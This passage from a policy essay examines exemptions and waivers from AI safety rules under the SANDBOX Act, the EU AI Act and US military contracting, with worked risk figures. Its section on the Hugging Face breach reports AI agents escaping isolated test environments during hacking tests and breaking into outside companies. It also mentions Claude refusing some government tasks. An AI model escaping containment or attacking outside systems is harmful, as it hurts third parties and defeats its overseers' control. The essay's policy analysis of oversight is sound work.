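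On appeal, the OSTP director considers whether the applicant has sufficiently addressed the agency's concerns. The director may also apply for waivers on the ground that they would advance AI in the United States, and any company can then ask to use the waivers that are granted. If an agency refuses one of the director's applications, the director rules on the appeal. Kraus notes that OSTP would therefore decide whether to approve its own request.

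The agency may have one remaining check, because a waiver takes effect only after the applicant signs an agreement with both the director and the head of the agency. The bill doesn't explain what happens if the agency head won't sign. The courts are a less certain check, because the bill's list of decisions that people may challenge in court includes an agency's recorded decision and the renewal of a waiver, but doesn't clearly include a waiver that the director grants on appeal.

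The director must renew a waiver unless circumstances have materially changed or the company is breaking its agreement and can't correct the problem. If an agency approved a waiver with little evidence about a rare danger, and the evidence is no better two years later, the director would have to renew it because nothing has changed.

The programme could also make exemptions permanent. Each year the director would recommend that Congress amend or repeal rules that companies had operated safely without. Kraus explains that Congress could adopt the recommendations by simple majorities, with no filibuster in the Senate. A few safe years are good evidence about common harms, such as billing errors or minor injuries, but very poor evidence about catastrophes. If 100 companies each operated for two years without a catastrophe, the rule of three would show only that each company's chance of one was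 below about 3 in 200, or 1.5%, a year, a limit 1,500 times as high as the floor in the invented case.

A waiver programme this broad could also weaken floors in other laws. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department write minimum requirements for how developers handle dangerous capabilities. If Congress passed both that bill and the SANDBOX Act as introduced, those requirements would probably be regulations that OSTP could waive. Nuclear safety has the same problem in principle. OSTP couldn't waive the "adequate protection" standard, because it is in a statute, but it could waive the detailed regulations that define protection in practice. An operator that wanted to run a reactor's equipment with AI could then seek an exemption either from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose rules bar any undue risk, or under the SANDBOX Act, which has no such bar. The nuclear statute might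 still give a court grounds to strike down a dangerous waiver, but only after somebody had sued.

### The case for the bill and the case against it

Cruz's argument is partly about China and partly about obsolete rules. In his statement to a Senate hearing, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, he argued that a sandbox would give entrepreneurs room to build within guardrails, and that the United States must lead in AI or live in a world shaped by Chinese surveillance. He also insisted that a sandbox "is NOT a free pass", because people using AI would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else. That is true of statutes and of regulations outside the waiver, but agencies could not enforce the waived regulations against a company that kept to its agreement.

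The point about obsolete rules is stronger. R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* argues that trial and error can improve public policy as it improves markets, and that old rules could block useful products in healthcare, transport and finance. Kraus cites examples from industry's answers to an OSTP request for information. The Chamber of Commerce wanted to relax the rule that lenders must explain why they refused someone credit, since some AI models are hard to explain. The Foundation for American Innovation pointed to transport rules that assume a human driver. Kraus accepts that slow regulation harms people, such as stroke patients who might benefit from AI diagnosis, but thinks that self-driving cars arguably need new standards rather than none.

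Hardly any of these waivers would come near a catastrophic-harm floor. A lender that can't explain its decisions may treat people unfairly, but it won't cause a single incident that kills 50 people. The sponsors could therefore add a floor to the bill and give up very little of what they want, which is probably the best argument for adding one.

Most critics object to the whole idea. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the bill would give companies "hall passes" from rules that protect the public, as Common Dreams reported. Goodwin argues in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that a White House office could give individual businesses nearly limitless exemptions with little oversight, which invites political favours. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* called the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

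Nabil (2025) favours sandboxes, and his criticism is more useful to a drafter. *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* argues that a sandbox exists so that regulators can learn which rules work, and that the bill treats it as a tool of industrial policy. Nabil objects that OSTP isn't a regulator and lacks the expertise of agencies it could overrule, such as the Food and Drug Administration. He also thinks the waivers are too broad and too long. He gives the maximum as twelve years, but that is the life of the whole programme, and a single waiver can last ten. Most sandboxes for financial firms limit testing to between six months and two years. Nabil recommends one to two years for AI, with a waiver only where a particular rule materially impedes testing or deployment.

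Nabil is also concerned about competition, because a company with a waiver can avoid costs that its rivals still have to pay, and the bill has no clear criteria for choosing who gets one. This unfairness matters for a floor too, because rivals with a legitimate grievance about one company's waiver will ask for the same waiver, and the risks from each waiver will add up.

There is little evidence that American sandboxes deliver the promised benefits. Nabil reports that at least ten states created sandboxes for financial technology and that several had admitted nobody by late 2021. Arizona had admitted 11 firms and Hawaii 16, while Britain's programme had taken more than 100 and Hong Kong's more than 200. Utah did better with a sandbox for legal services, which accepted 31 firms in its first year. Participation is a poor proxy for economic benefit, but a sandbox can't produce benefits without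 participants. A reviewer should be wary of an application that assumes large gains from sandbox participation alone.

Congress hadn't passed the bill by February 2026, the date of AGORA's copy. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Cruz stands to lose his committee chair. Anyone drafting a similar bill could still start from its text.

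### Exemptions with limits in Texas and the EU

Texas has a sandbox with some requirements that can't be waived, which the federal bill lacks. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, the state normally can't punish a participant for breaking a law or regulation that it has waived for the test. But the requirements of Subchapter B of Chapter 552 "may not be waived", and the attorney general can take a participant to court for breaking them. The next section of the code also requires an applicant to get approval from the department that runs the programme and from any other agency concerned before it starts testing. These rules took effect on January 1, 2026.

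The one-sentence Texas clause allows no exceptions for jobs or growth. It is a good model for the form of a floor, but it covers only what the legislature puts in the protected subchapter. To use it against catastrophic harm, a drafter would have to put a requirement about catastrophic harm there. That requirement would then apply to the agency's approval, any appeal and every renewal, because none of the officials involved would have the power to waive it.

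Article 2(12) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that developers release under free and open-source licences, which let other people use and change them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) explains that the exemption does not cover systems that are classed as high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or have special disclosure duties. The economic case for open source is therefore irrelevant for those systems. Europe's legislators considered this case when they wrote the Act, and officials cannot reconsider it for a particular developer.

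This limit isn't a floor against catastrophic harm, since the high-risk category includes areas such as education, where the concern is mostly fairness to students. A drafter could use the same structure but define the limit by dangerous capabilities.

The EU's approach is also easier to exploit than a waiver, because no one reviews an application. Yew and colleagues note that the Act does not exactly define a free and open-source licence. They describe "open-washing", in which a company claims the benefits of openness while withholding documentation, restricting the licence, or releasing a model that needs hardware hardly anyone can afford. A company could also release a model without its safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. They worry that European firms would find such a model unusable, but the greater worry for a catastrophic-harm floor is that it would be very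 useful to malicious users. A regulator also cannot undo a mistaken exemption, because people who have downloaded the model can keep it after the exemption ends.

### Research exclusions and how firms could use them

The AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) covers AI systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) covers research and testing before a product reaches the market. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, explain that these articles allow universities and security firms to build prototype hacking tools so that defenders can prepare for real ones.

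The case for such exclusions is that researchers often don't know what they are building until they have built it, so they can't complete a safety file in advance. They also have less money than large companies, and society gets much of the benefit of their work. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. A university team might abandon a project because of these costs.

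The same costs give companies a reason to call their work research. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue, so they also have a strong reason to stay within the letter of the law while doing so. Yew and colleagues call this "avoision", meaning conduct between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. They count a strategy as avoision if it obeys the letter of the Act, defeats its purpose and makes economic sense.

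Yew and colleagues describe several ways to use the research exemption in Article 2(6), which doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. A company could organise work aimed at the market as research, use it to hire the best people and collect patents, and start complying only when it was ready to sell. By then it might have few competitors left. It could also run research and product teams side by side, or use the same people for both, and avoid asking whether unregulated models and data were ending up in products, which Yew and colleagues call wilful blindness. Datasets released only for research have already been used commercially, sometimes because a company arranged it. Other scholars whom Yew and colleagues cite suggest that a provider could describe the use of a high-risk system on real people as an experiment.

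The Act was too new for Yew and colleagues to have much direct evidence that companies were doing any of this, so they relied on comparisons with other fields. Japan, for instance, killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the international whaling rules. More reassuringly, American courts rejected the claims of several defendants in patent cases that their profitable activities were experiments. A research exemption can therefore serve its purpose if someone is willing to enforce it, though a court will usually do so only after the event.

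Much of the harm that concerns Yew and colleagues is to competition and the sharing of knowledge. One response they discuss is to expect companies that use the research exemption to publish their results, which would make it harder to disguise commercial work as research. But if a company had found an easier way to make a pathogen or attack a power grid, the floor should certainly not require it to publish. A drafter who wants openness from researchers needs an exception for results that would themselves add catastrophic risk.

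The wording of the exclusions also creates a timing problem. Happe and colleagues think that publishing a hacking agent under an open-source licence might count as putting it into service, in which case the Act could apply if the agent was high-risk. The Act may therefore start to apply at release, which makes sense for a medical device or a hiring tool because neither can hurt the public while it stays in the laboratory. But a model that can break into computers may be able to hurt people before it is released.

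### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards because the test was meant to bring out the models' abilities. An OpenAI agent, a program that carries out a long task on its own, was using two of the company's models, one of them an unreleased prototype. The agent escaped its isolated test environment and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's.

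Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it was responsible. The agent also compromised a client of Modal, another technology firm. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

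None of these breaches was a catastrophe by the standards of any current law or bill, and estimating how often tests go wrong would require knowing how many tests the companies ran. But disclosures in a single month showed that two leading developers had harmed outsiders through different failures of isolation. Lawmakers can no longer assume that an unreleased model is harmless. Testing for dangerous capabilities may be riskier than ordinary use in one respect, because the testers remove the safeguards and tell the model to attack something.

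The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, would still miss much of this because it excludes incidents during testing. Broadband Breakfast reports that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave, so if every success were a reportable incident, developers would have to report each one to the government, and some would test less. The drafters seem to have assumed that tests would have no effects outside the test environment. They could have limited the exclusion to incidents where that was true, and required a report as soon as a model reached someone else's computer.

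Changing that one phrase wouldn't be enough. The bill covers only systems that an operator offers to other people and that earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It therefore excludes unreleased prototypes, which have earned nothing, and would exclude even a very capable new model for some time after its launch. A revenue threshold is a reasonable way to spare small companies, but revenue is a poor indicator of what a model could do in a test.

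The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Representative Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, wanted Congress to pass it before the term ended in January.

Lau and colleagues report that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July to create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. More testing is likely whether or not the bill passes. Laws like this are a good way to find out whether a model exceeds a capability limit, but they also mean that more people will run dangerous tests. A law that requires testing should therefore apply the floor to the tests too.

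### Sorting research by its danger

Articles 2(6) and 2(8) exempt research based on its purpose and stage. An international treaty on AI that researchers proposed in November 2025 would instead regulate research by how dangerous it is, sorting it into controlled and prohibited kinds. Under a design like that, neither a scientist's good intentions nor the lack of a plan to sell the result would exempt an experiment.

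Basing the floor on what a model can do works better than basing it on the developer's purpose, because a sincere researcher can cause a catastrophe as easily as a cynical company can. It also makes the rules harder to get around, since a company gains nothing by calling a product "research".

The main difficulty is classifying work before anyone knows how it will turn out. If the prohibited category is too wide, it will stop research that makes AI safer, including tests like OpenAI's, which developers need to learn what their models can do. A category that is too narrow will miss dangerous work the drafters did not foresee. In practice, officials rely mostly on the controlled category, because they can permit work under conditions and tighten those conditions as they learn more.

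From 2014 to 2017, the US government set a precedent in biology by pausing funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which can make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. It let some projects continue as exceptions. All of the work was research, but the government chose what to pause based on what the experiments might produce. The pause worked by withholding public money. AI companies pay for most of their own research, so a comparable limit on them would have to be a legal requirement.

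A legislature could get most of the benefit of regulating research without regulating all of it. It could keep a broad exclusion for ordinary research but withdraw it for a short list of activities, such as running a frontier model with its safeguards off and instructions to attack computers. A developer could still run that test after showing an independent reviewer that the test environment had no route to the internet. OpenAI's agent escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, so the reviewer would need to try to break out of the test environment, not just read the developer's description of it.

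## Granting exemptions for security reasons

When an army asks for an exemption, the applicant and the official who decides both work for the government and may answer to the same president, whereas the official who decides on a company's request normally doesn't work for the company. Much of the evidence is secret, so outside scientists and courts can't easily check it. The systems may also be unusually dangerous, because soldiers and spies want models to do things that developers would normally block.

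The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an example involving Anthropic's Claude models. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that scores requests for risk but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The terms of use for the Pentagon were also looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations. An agency that fights hackers has good reasons to want this arrangement, but it leaves the customer mostly responsible for preventing misuse.

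### Leaving the state out of the definition

The simplest way to free security agencies from a rule is to exclude them from its scope. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act leaves out AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public agency or a company. A product with both military and civilian uses doesn't qualify.

Like the Act's research exclusions, this boundary is weak because it depends on purpose, and a model can be just as dangerous whatever its buyer wants it for. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that dangerous capabilities arise when a developer trains a model, and that every system built on the model inherits them. A military version with its filters removed is probably more dangerous than the civilian one, and at least as harmful if stolen.

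Most countries haven't faced this problem yet because they have no rule to exempt their militaries from. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, counting the EU as one, and found that only the EU puts a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Legislatures elsewhere can still write the duty and its security exclusion together, which is easier than narrowing an exclusion that a defence ministry already relies on.

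The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would exclude the federal government's activity less visibly, through its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition otherwise depends on the size of the harm and how it happens, but it leaves out any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so every duty that uses the term leaves out those risks too. Developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and independent organisations would check whether the largest developers had reduced those risks enough. Neither would have to consider what might happen if the Air Force lawfully connected a model to its weapons.

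Some protection would survive. The risk of theft would still count, because a thief who steals a model from a military contractor isn't the federal government. The bill also lists stolen weights and loss of control of a model as "critical safety incidents", whether or not they involve a catastrophic risk. It is less clear what happens when a lawful operation goes wrong. If a military AI agent escaped its operators' control and shut down a hospital network, the government could argue that the risk came from a lawful operation, and a developer could argue that it never had to plan for that risk.

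"Lawful" is also a weak limit because an activity is lawful unless some law forbids it. The Constitution, the criminal law and the laws of war still apply to the government, but they mostly concern whom it may harm and why. They rarely determine how reliable a model must be before anyone relies on it. If the main federal law on frontier models doesn't set a reliability standard for the government, requiring its activities to be lawful won't set one.

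The law could excuse the army, other security agencies and their suppliers from publishing plans, using outside auditors or waiting for public comment. The definition of catastrophic harm and the maximum added risk would stay the same for everyone.

### A finding that ends the weighing

Some laws require a balancing test but let one official override it by declaring that security requires an exemption. The US Endangered Species Act, for example, forbids federal agencies to take actions likely to jeopardise a species' survival, which is close to a floor. A committee of senior officials, nicknamed the "God Squad", can grant exemptions. It normally weighs a project's benefits against those of alternatives that would spare the species, but it must grant the exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it "necessary for reasons of national security".

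Nobody used this clause for decades. The Endangered Species Committee had convened three times before 2026, each time to consider an ordinary application, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Endangered Species Act 'God Squad' Exempts Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*. On March 13, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the committee a finding about oil and gas production in the Gulf of Mexico. The committee met on March 31 and granted the exemption the same day, based on his finding (Endangered Species Committee, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *ESA "God Squad" Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) describes this as the first exemption of any kind in more than 30 years and the first sought on security grounds.

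Hegseth's reasons were mostly about lawsuits. E&E News' *Trump officials focus on litigation in endangered species exemption* reports that he wrote that environmental litigation was "beginning to chill oil and gas development" and named three cases. The United States was then at war with Iran, and PBS's *Trump's Endangered Species Committee exempts oil and gas drilling in the Gulf* (2026) reports that he argued the lawsuits threatened domestic energy supplies.

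Energy supply is a real security interest in wartime, but lawsuits are one of the few ways outsiders can make an agency obey a rule. If officials can justify an exemption by the need to stop lawsuits, they can remove both the rule and a means of enforcing it. A defence secretary could similarly argue that disputes over AI safety testing were slowing the delivery of military models.

The clause's history can support either side. Its defenders can say that officials didn't use it for decades, which suggests that they don't invoke security lightly. They can also point out that the exemption wasn't total. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* quotes the committee's description of the exempted activities, which includes protective measures from earlier wildlife reviews. But the first use covered all oil and gas activity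 in the Gulf's federal waters, and Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp (2026), in *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections*, call it the broadest exemption in the law's history. A drafter shouldn't assume that an unused clause will have narrow effects.

If an AI law included the same clause, one signature could remove the floor. To prevent this, the law could make the Secretary's finding of necessity conclusive in the later weighing of benefits against risks, but give it no effect on whether the exemption adds too much catastrophic risk. The finding is about benefits, because it establishes how badly the country needs the system, and a floor-first test considers benefits only after the exemption has passed the floor.

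### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Where the law has no floor for military AI, a supplier can still set limits by contract. Anthropic tried this, and the resulting dispute with the Pentagon is unusually well documented because it went to court.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat those terms as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

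Both limits resemble a floor against catastrophic harm in that the supplier wanted them to hold however useful the forbidden activity might be. But neither is such a floor, because mass surveillance needn't kill anyone and an autonomous weapon might kill only a few people at a time.

Anthropic's argument was partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". If so, a promise to stay within the law offers less protection than it seems to. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

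Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" when he met the company on February 24, 2026, but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He had already ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He later wrote in a public statement that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", should decide the fate of the armed forces.

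This is a good argument against leaving the floor to suppliers. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a different company could set foolish limits or none. Anthropic also couldn't have enforced its limits by technical means, because it couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model. But voters also elect Congress, so the same argument is a reason for Congress to write a floor into statute.

The Pentagon also objected to how waivers would work in practice. In a court declaration, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. He had earlier described this as an "approval role" in operational decisions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond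 its usage policies.

Even if the company meant its offer to be generous, Michael was right that an officer can't wait for a company's executives to confer during a missile attack. But with a limit that nobody may waive, nobody has to ask for permission during an operation, because reviewers can decide whether a system meets the floor before the army starts using it. The Pentagon's complaint is therefore a much stronger argument against case-by-case waivers in combat than against floors.

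Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the limits. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

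### Who can check a claim of necessity

Anthropic challenged one designation before Judge Lin in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit. The two cases had the same facts and record, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), but the courts reached opposite results. FASCSA is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

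| Issue | California court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Milder measures | No sign of which ones the Pentagon had considered | Pentagon had shown that none was available |
| Procedures it skipped | Errors were not harmless | Errors were harmless |
| Reason for the designation | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal to accept a contract term |
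| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | Pentagon won, two judges to one |

The difference between "adversary" and "any person" explains much of the split. A company that openly refuses a contract term is hardly a saboteur, but under "any person" the government doesn't have to show that it is one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's finding was reasonable, and read ambiguous wording in the government's favour because national security was involved. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this statute also required malicious intent.

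The government has to show much less under a test of reasonableness than under a test of whether it is right. Judge Lin called the record "slim". It contained a four-page memorandum warning of hidden "backdoors", but no explanation of how one could work. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it could neither reach nor alter a model after delivery, and it dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also relied on occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

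At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas was concerned that Claude was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. If unpredictability is a good reason to keep one supplier out of military systems, it is also a good reason to test every supplier's model before the military relies on it.

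The government can't enforce the designation that Judge Lin struck down, but the other remains in force. These rulings may not be final. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on October 13 and that the government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

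For now, suppliers have a reason to be careful about setting their own limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could use the ruling against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its plans. A legislature therefore can't count on contracts to protect the floor.

Judges have a respectable reason to defer. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Soldiers might die if the court wrongly interfered, which is a graver harm than one company losing money because the court wrongly deferred.

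A court that wrongly defers to the government on an exemption from a catastrophic-harm floor could allow a disaster that kills thousands of civilians. Judges who accept the April reasoning could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about a floor, although they would still know less than the military about its needs.

Courts might also never hear a challenge to a secret exemption, because people living near a secret military system may not know that it exists, let alone that an official has exempted it from a safety rule. Anthropic, by contrast, knew about its designation, had lawyers and could show that it was losing business. Opponents of the Gulf exemption could read the committee's order in the Federal Register (2026). When an exemption is secret, the closest substitute for publishing the order is probably to notify a legislative committee that can read classified papers.

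Notice alone doesn't guarantee much. Section 3252, the statute in the California case, requires the Secretary to consult officials, state in writing that milder measures aren't reasonably available, and tell congressional committees why. Hegseth sent the committees letters but didn't say in them which milder measures his department had considered. A duty to explain is more useful if the exemption has no effect until the explanation is complete. Otherwise a court may decide, as the D.C. Circuit did about the procedures in FASCSA, that skipping a step was harmless.

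Few people in this dispute argue that courts should have no role. Nearly 150 former judges told the D.C. Circuit that it shouldn't defer simply because the government invokes national security (Foretek, 2026, *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference*). Thayer takes the Pentagon's side in a statement for the America First Policy Institute, but agrees that national security can't be "a phrase that ends judicial review" (2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Courts do sometimes reject official claims of urgency. In December the D.C. Circuit refused to reconsider a decision against an Energy Department emergency order that would have kept a Michigan coal plant open (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*).

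The title of Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* offers drafters a useful principle. Generals are experts on what an enemy can do and how urgently they need a weapon, but they have no special knowledge of how often a language model will ignore an instruction, and the military service that wants the model is badly placed to judge. An exemption law can let the defence department judge need and have technical reviewers outside the department, with security clearances and the power to refuse, judge catastrophic risk.

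### The case for broad security exemptions

The best argument against a floor for the military is that weapons can prevent catastrophes as well as cause them. A country that falls behind a rival, which may have no floor of its own, might fail to deter an attack that kills far more people than any AI accident would. A law based only on the danger that an exemption adds can forbid a system that would have made everyone safer.

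Suppose a new air-defence model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe but reduces the yearly chance of an equally deadly attack by 1 in 1,000. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier case. With a floor of 1 in 100,000, the reviewer must refuse the exemption. The total yearly chance of catastrophe is then 9 in 10,000 higher than if the model were in use.

A company that wants to release a product early can't make this argument about its profits, because profits don't protect against catastrophe. The military's argument is harder to answer because it concerns the same kind of harm the floor is meant to prevent. A drafter could address this by applying the floor to the net change in catastrophic risk, which is the risk the system adds minus the risk it removes. The floor would still be cost-blind, since the calculation would exclude jobs, profits and convenience.

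But the subtraction would be easy to abuse. The service that wants the weapon would supply the figure for prevented attacks, basing it on secret guesses about a foreign government's intentions. That figure would probably be even less reliable than the estimate of AI accidents. It could also be wrong because the rival reacts, for instance by rushing its own untested system into use.

If a law allows the subtraction, it should require equally strong evidence for both figures. A reviewer who would reject a company's ambiguous evidence of safety shouldn't accept ambiguous evidence of deterrence from the armed forces. Few applications would pass, and some mistaken refusals would lead to deaths. A legislature that adopts a floor for its armed forces has to accept that possibility or leave the decision to the people most confident in their own weapons.

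Speed is a more ordinary problem. An enemy can appear with a new drone or computer virus within days, and a 60-day review of the response would take far too long. On a related point, Thayer argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of a vital system. Commanders need to know before a battle that their equipment will work.

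Most military AI takes longer to deploy, though. Anthropic's clearance alone took 18 months. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies already test each new Claude model's security and behavior before they approve it for operations. The armed forces accept these delays because faulty or compromised software is dangerous to them. Tests for catastrophic failures could run alongside these tests, so they needn't add much delay.

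For real emergencies, reviewers could approve types of system in advance, such as defensive tools that run only on the military's own networks. A commander could then use a new tool of an approved type immediately. This would shorten the review without lowering the floor, but somebody would have to check afterwards that the tool was of the approved type.

Publishing how a military model fails could help an enemy defeat it. This mostly rules out public comment and published safety cases, which help keep civilian reviewers honest, but a reviewer with a security clearance can still examine the model and its test results.

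Reviewers who are both cleared and independent are hard to find. People with clearances and knowledge of military AI have often worked for the armed forces or their suppliers, and many hope to do so again. A legislature can reduce the pressure on reviewers by placing them in a separate agency with its own budget, and by letting them report disagreements directly to a committee that can read the evidence.

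## Weighing one application and counting all of them

An exemption that meets the floor must still be worth granting. The reviewer, whether a civilian agency or a panel with security clearances, can decide this in three steps. It checks that the exemption would serve its stated aim, looks for a narrower exemption that would do nearly as well, and only then compares the benefits with the marginal risk. Courts in Germany, Canada and the EU follow much the same order when they judge laws that restrict rights, a method called proportionality. This order saves work because the final comparison is the hardest step to check, and the reviewer can skip it if an application fails earlier.

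### Judging a single application

Applicants should describe the benefits of the exemption, but they often describe the benefits of their product. A developer that wants to skip a 60-day review might point to the drugs its model will help discover, but the exemption would only make that help available two months sooner. The useful evidence is therefore about the effects of delay, such as a contract that would lapse or a flu season that would pass. If the $2 billion in the invented case were the model's value over a full year, rather than the value of skipping the review, the exemption would be worth 60/365 of that, or about $330 million.

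For the second step, car regulation has a good example of a narrow exemption. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, let Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox charge for rides in a vehicle with no steering wheel. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), NHTSA waived certain requirements in eight safety standards, including those on windscreen wipers and rear visibility. Under the exemption's conditions, Zoox can't sell the vehicles to the public, must keep its remote operators in the United States and must publish maps of where the vehicles run, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*.

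An AI reviewer has similar options. It could shorten the review to 20 days, limit the release to named customers, or waive the paperwork but keep the tests. Applicants tend to omit these options and compare a full exemption with none, which makes the benefit look as large as possible. A reviewer can require the applicant to estimate the cost of at least one narrower exemption. It should also ask the staff who administer the rule to suggest another, since the applicant has little reason to look hard for one.

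In the last step, the reviewer needs to know who gains, by how much and at whose expense. An applicant can inflate the total by counting its revenue and then counting the wages it pays out of that revenue. It can also count customers who would only be switching from an equally good rival. If $600 million of the developer's $1 billion profit came from rivals' customers in this way, the economy as a whole would gain only the other $400 million. (The SANDBOX Act would count the applicant's own efficiency as a benefit, so a reviewer working under it would have less reason to make this correction.)

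The risk side needs the same independent check on scenarios and baselines as the floor does. It should also include smaller harms. If a model gives bad medical advice to thousands of people, that harm counts against its benefits, even though it may come nowhere near breaching the floor.

### The invented case worked through

The developer's exemption adds a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the cost:

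1/10,000 × $100 billion = $10 million a year

The benefits are $2 billion a year, or 200 times as much. Without the developer's profit, they are still 100 times as much. A reviewer who uses pure balancing will readily grant this exemption.

A reviewer who applies the floor first will refuse the application without considering the $2 billion, because the added chance of catastrophic harm is ten times the floor of 1 in 100,000.

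That refusal gives up $2 billion a year to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe. It is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be at least as bad as losing $20 trillion ($2 billion × 10,000), which is 200 times the cost in the application and about two-thirds of what the American economy produces in a year.

The implied price falls if the applicant can be given something less than a full exemption. Suppose a 20-day review would preserve $1.5 billion of the benefits and add a risk of only 1 in 200,000, which is half the floor, so the reviewer can grant it. Refusing the full exemption then costs $500 million a year and avoids a risk of 9.5 in 100,000, so the implied price is about $5.3 trillion. That is still large, but nearly three-quarters of the original price came from assuming that the only options were a full exemption or nothing.

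### The objection from price

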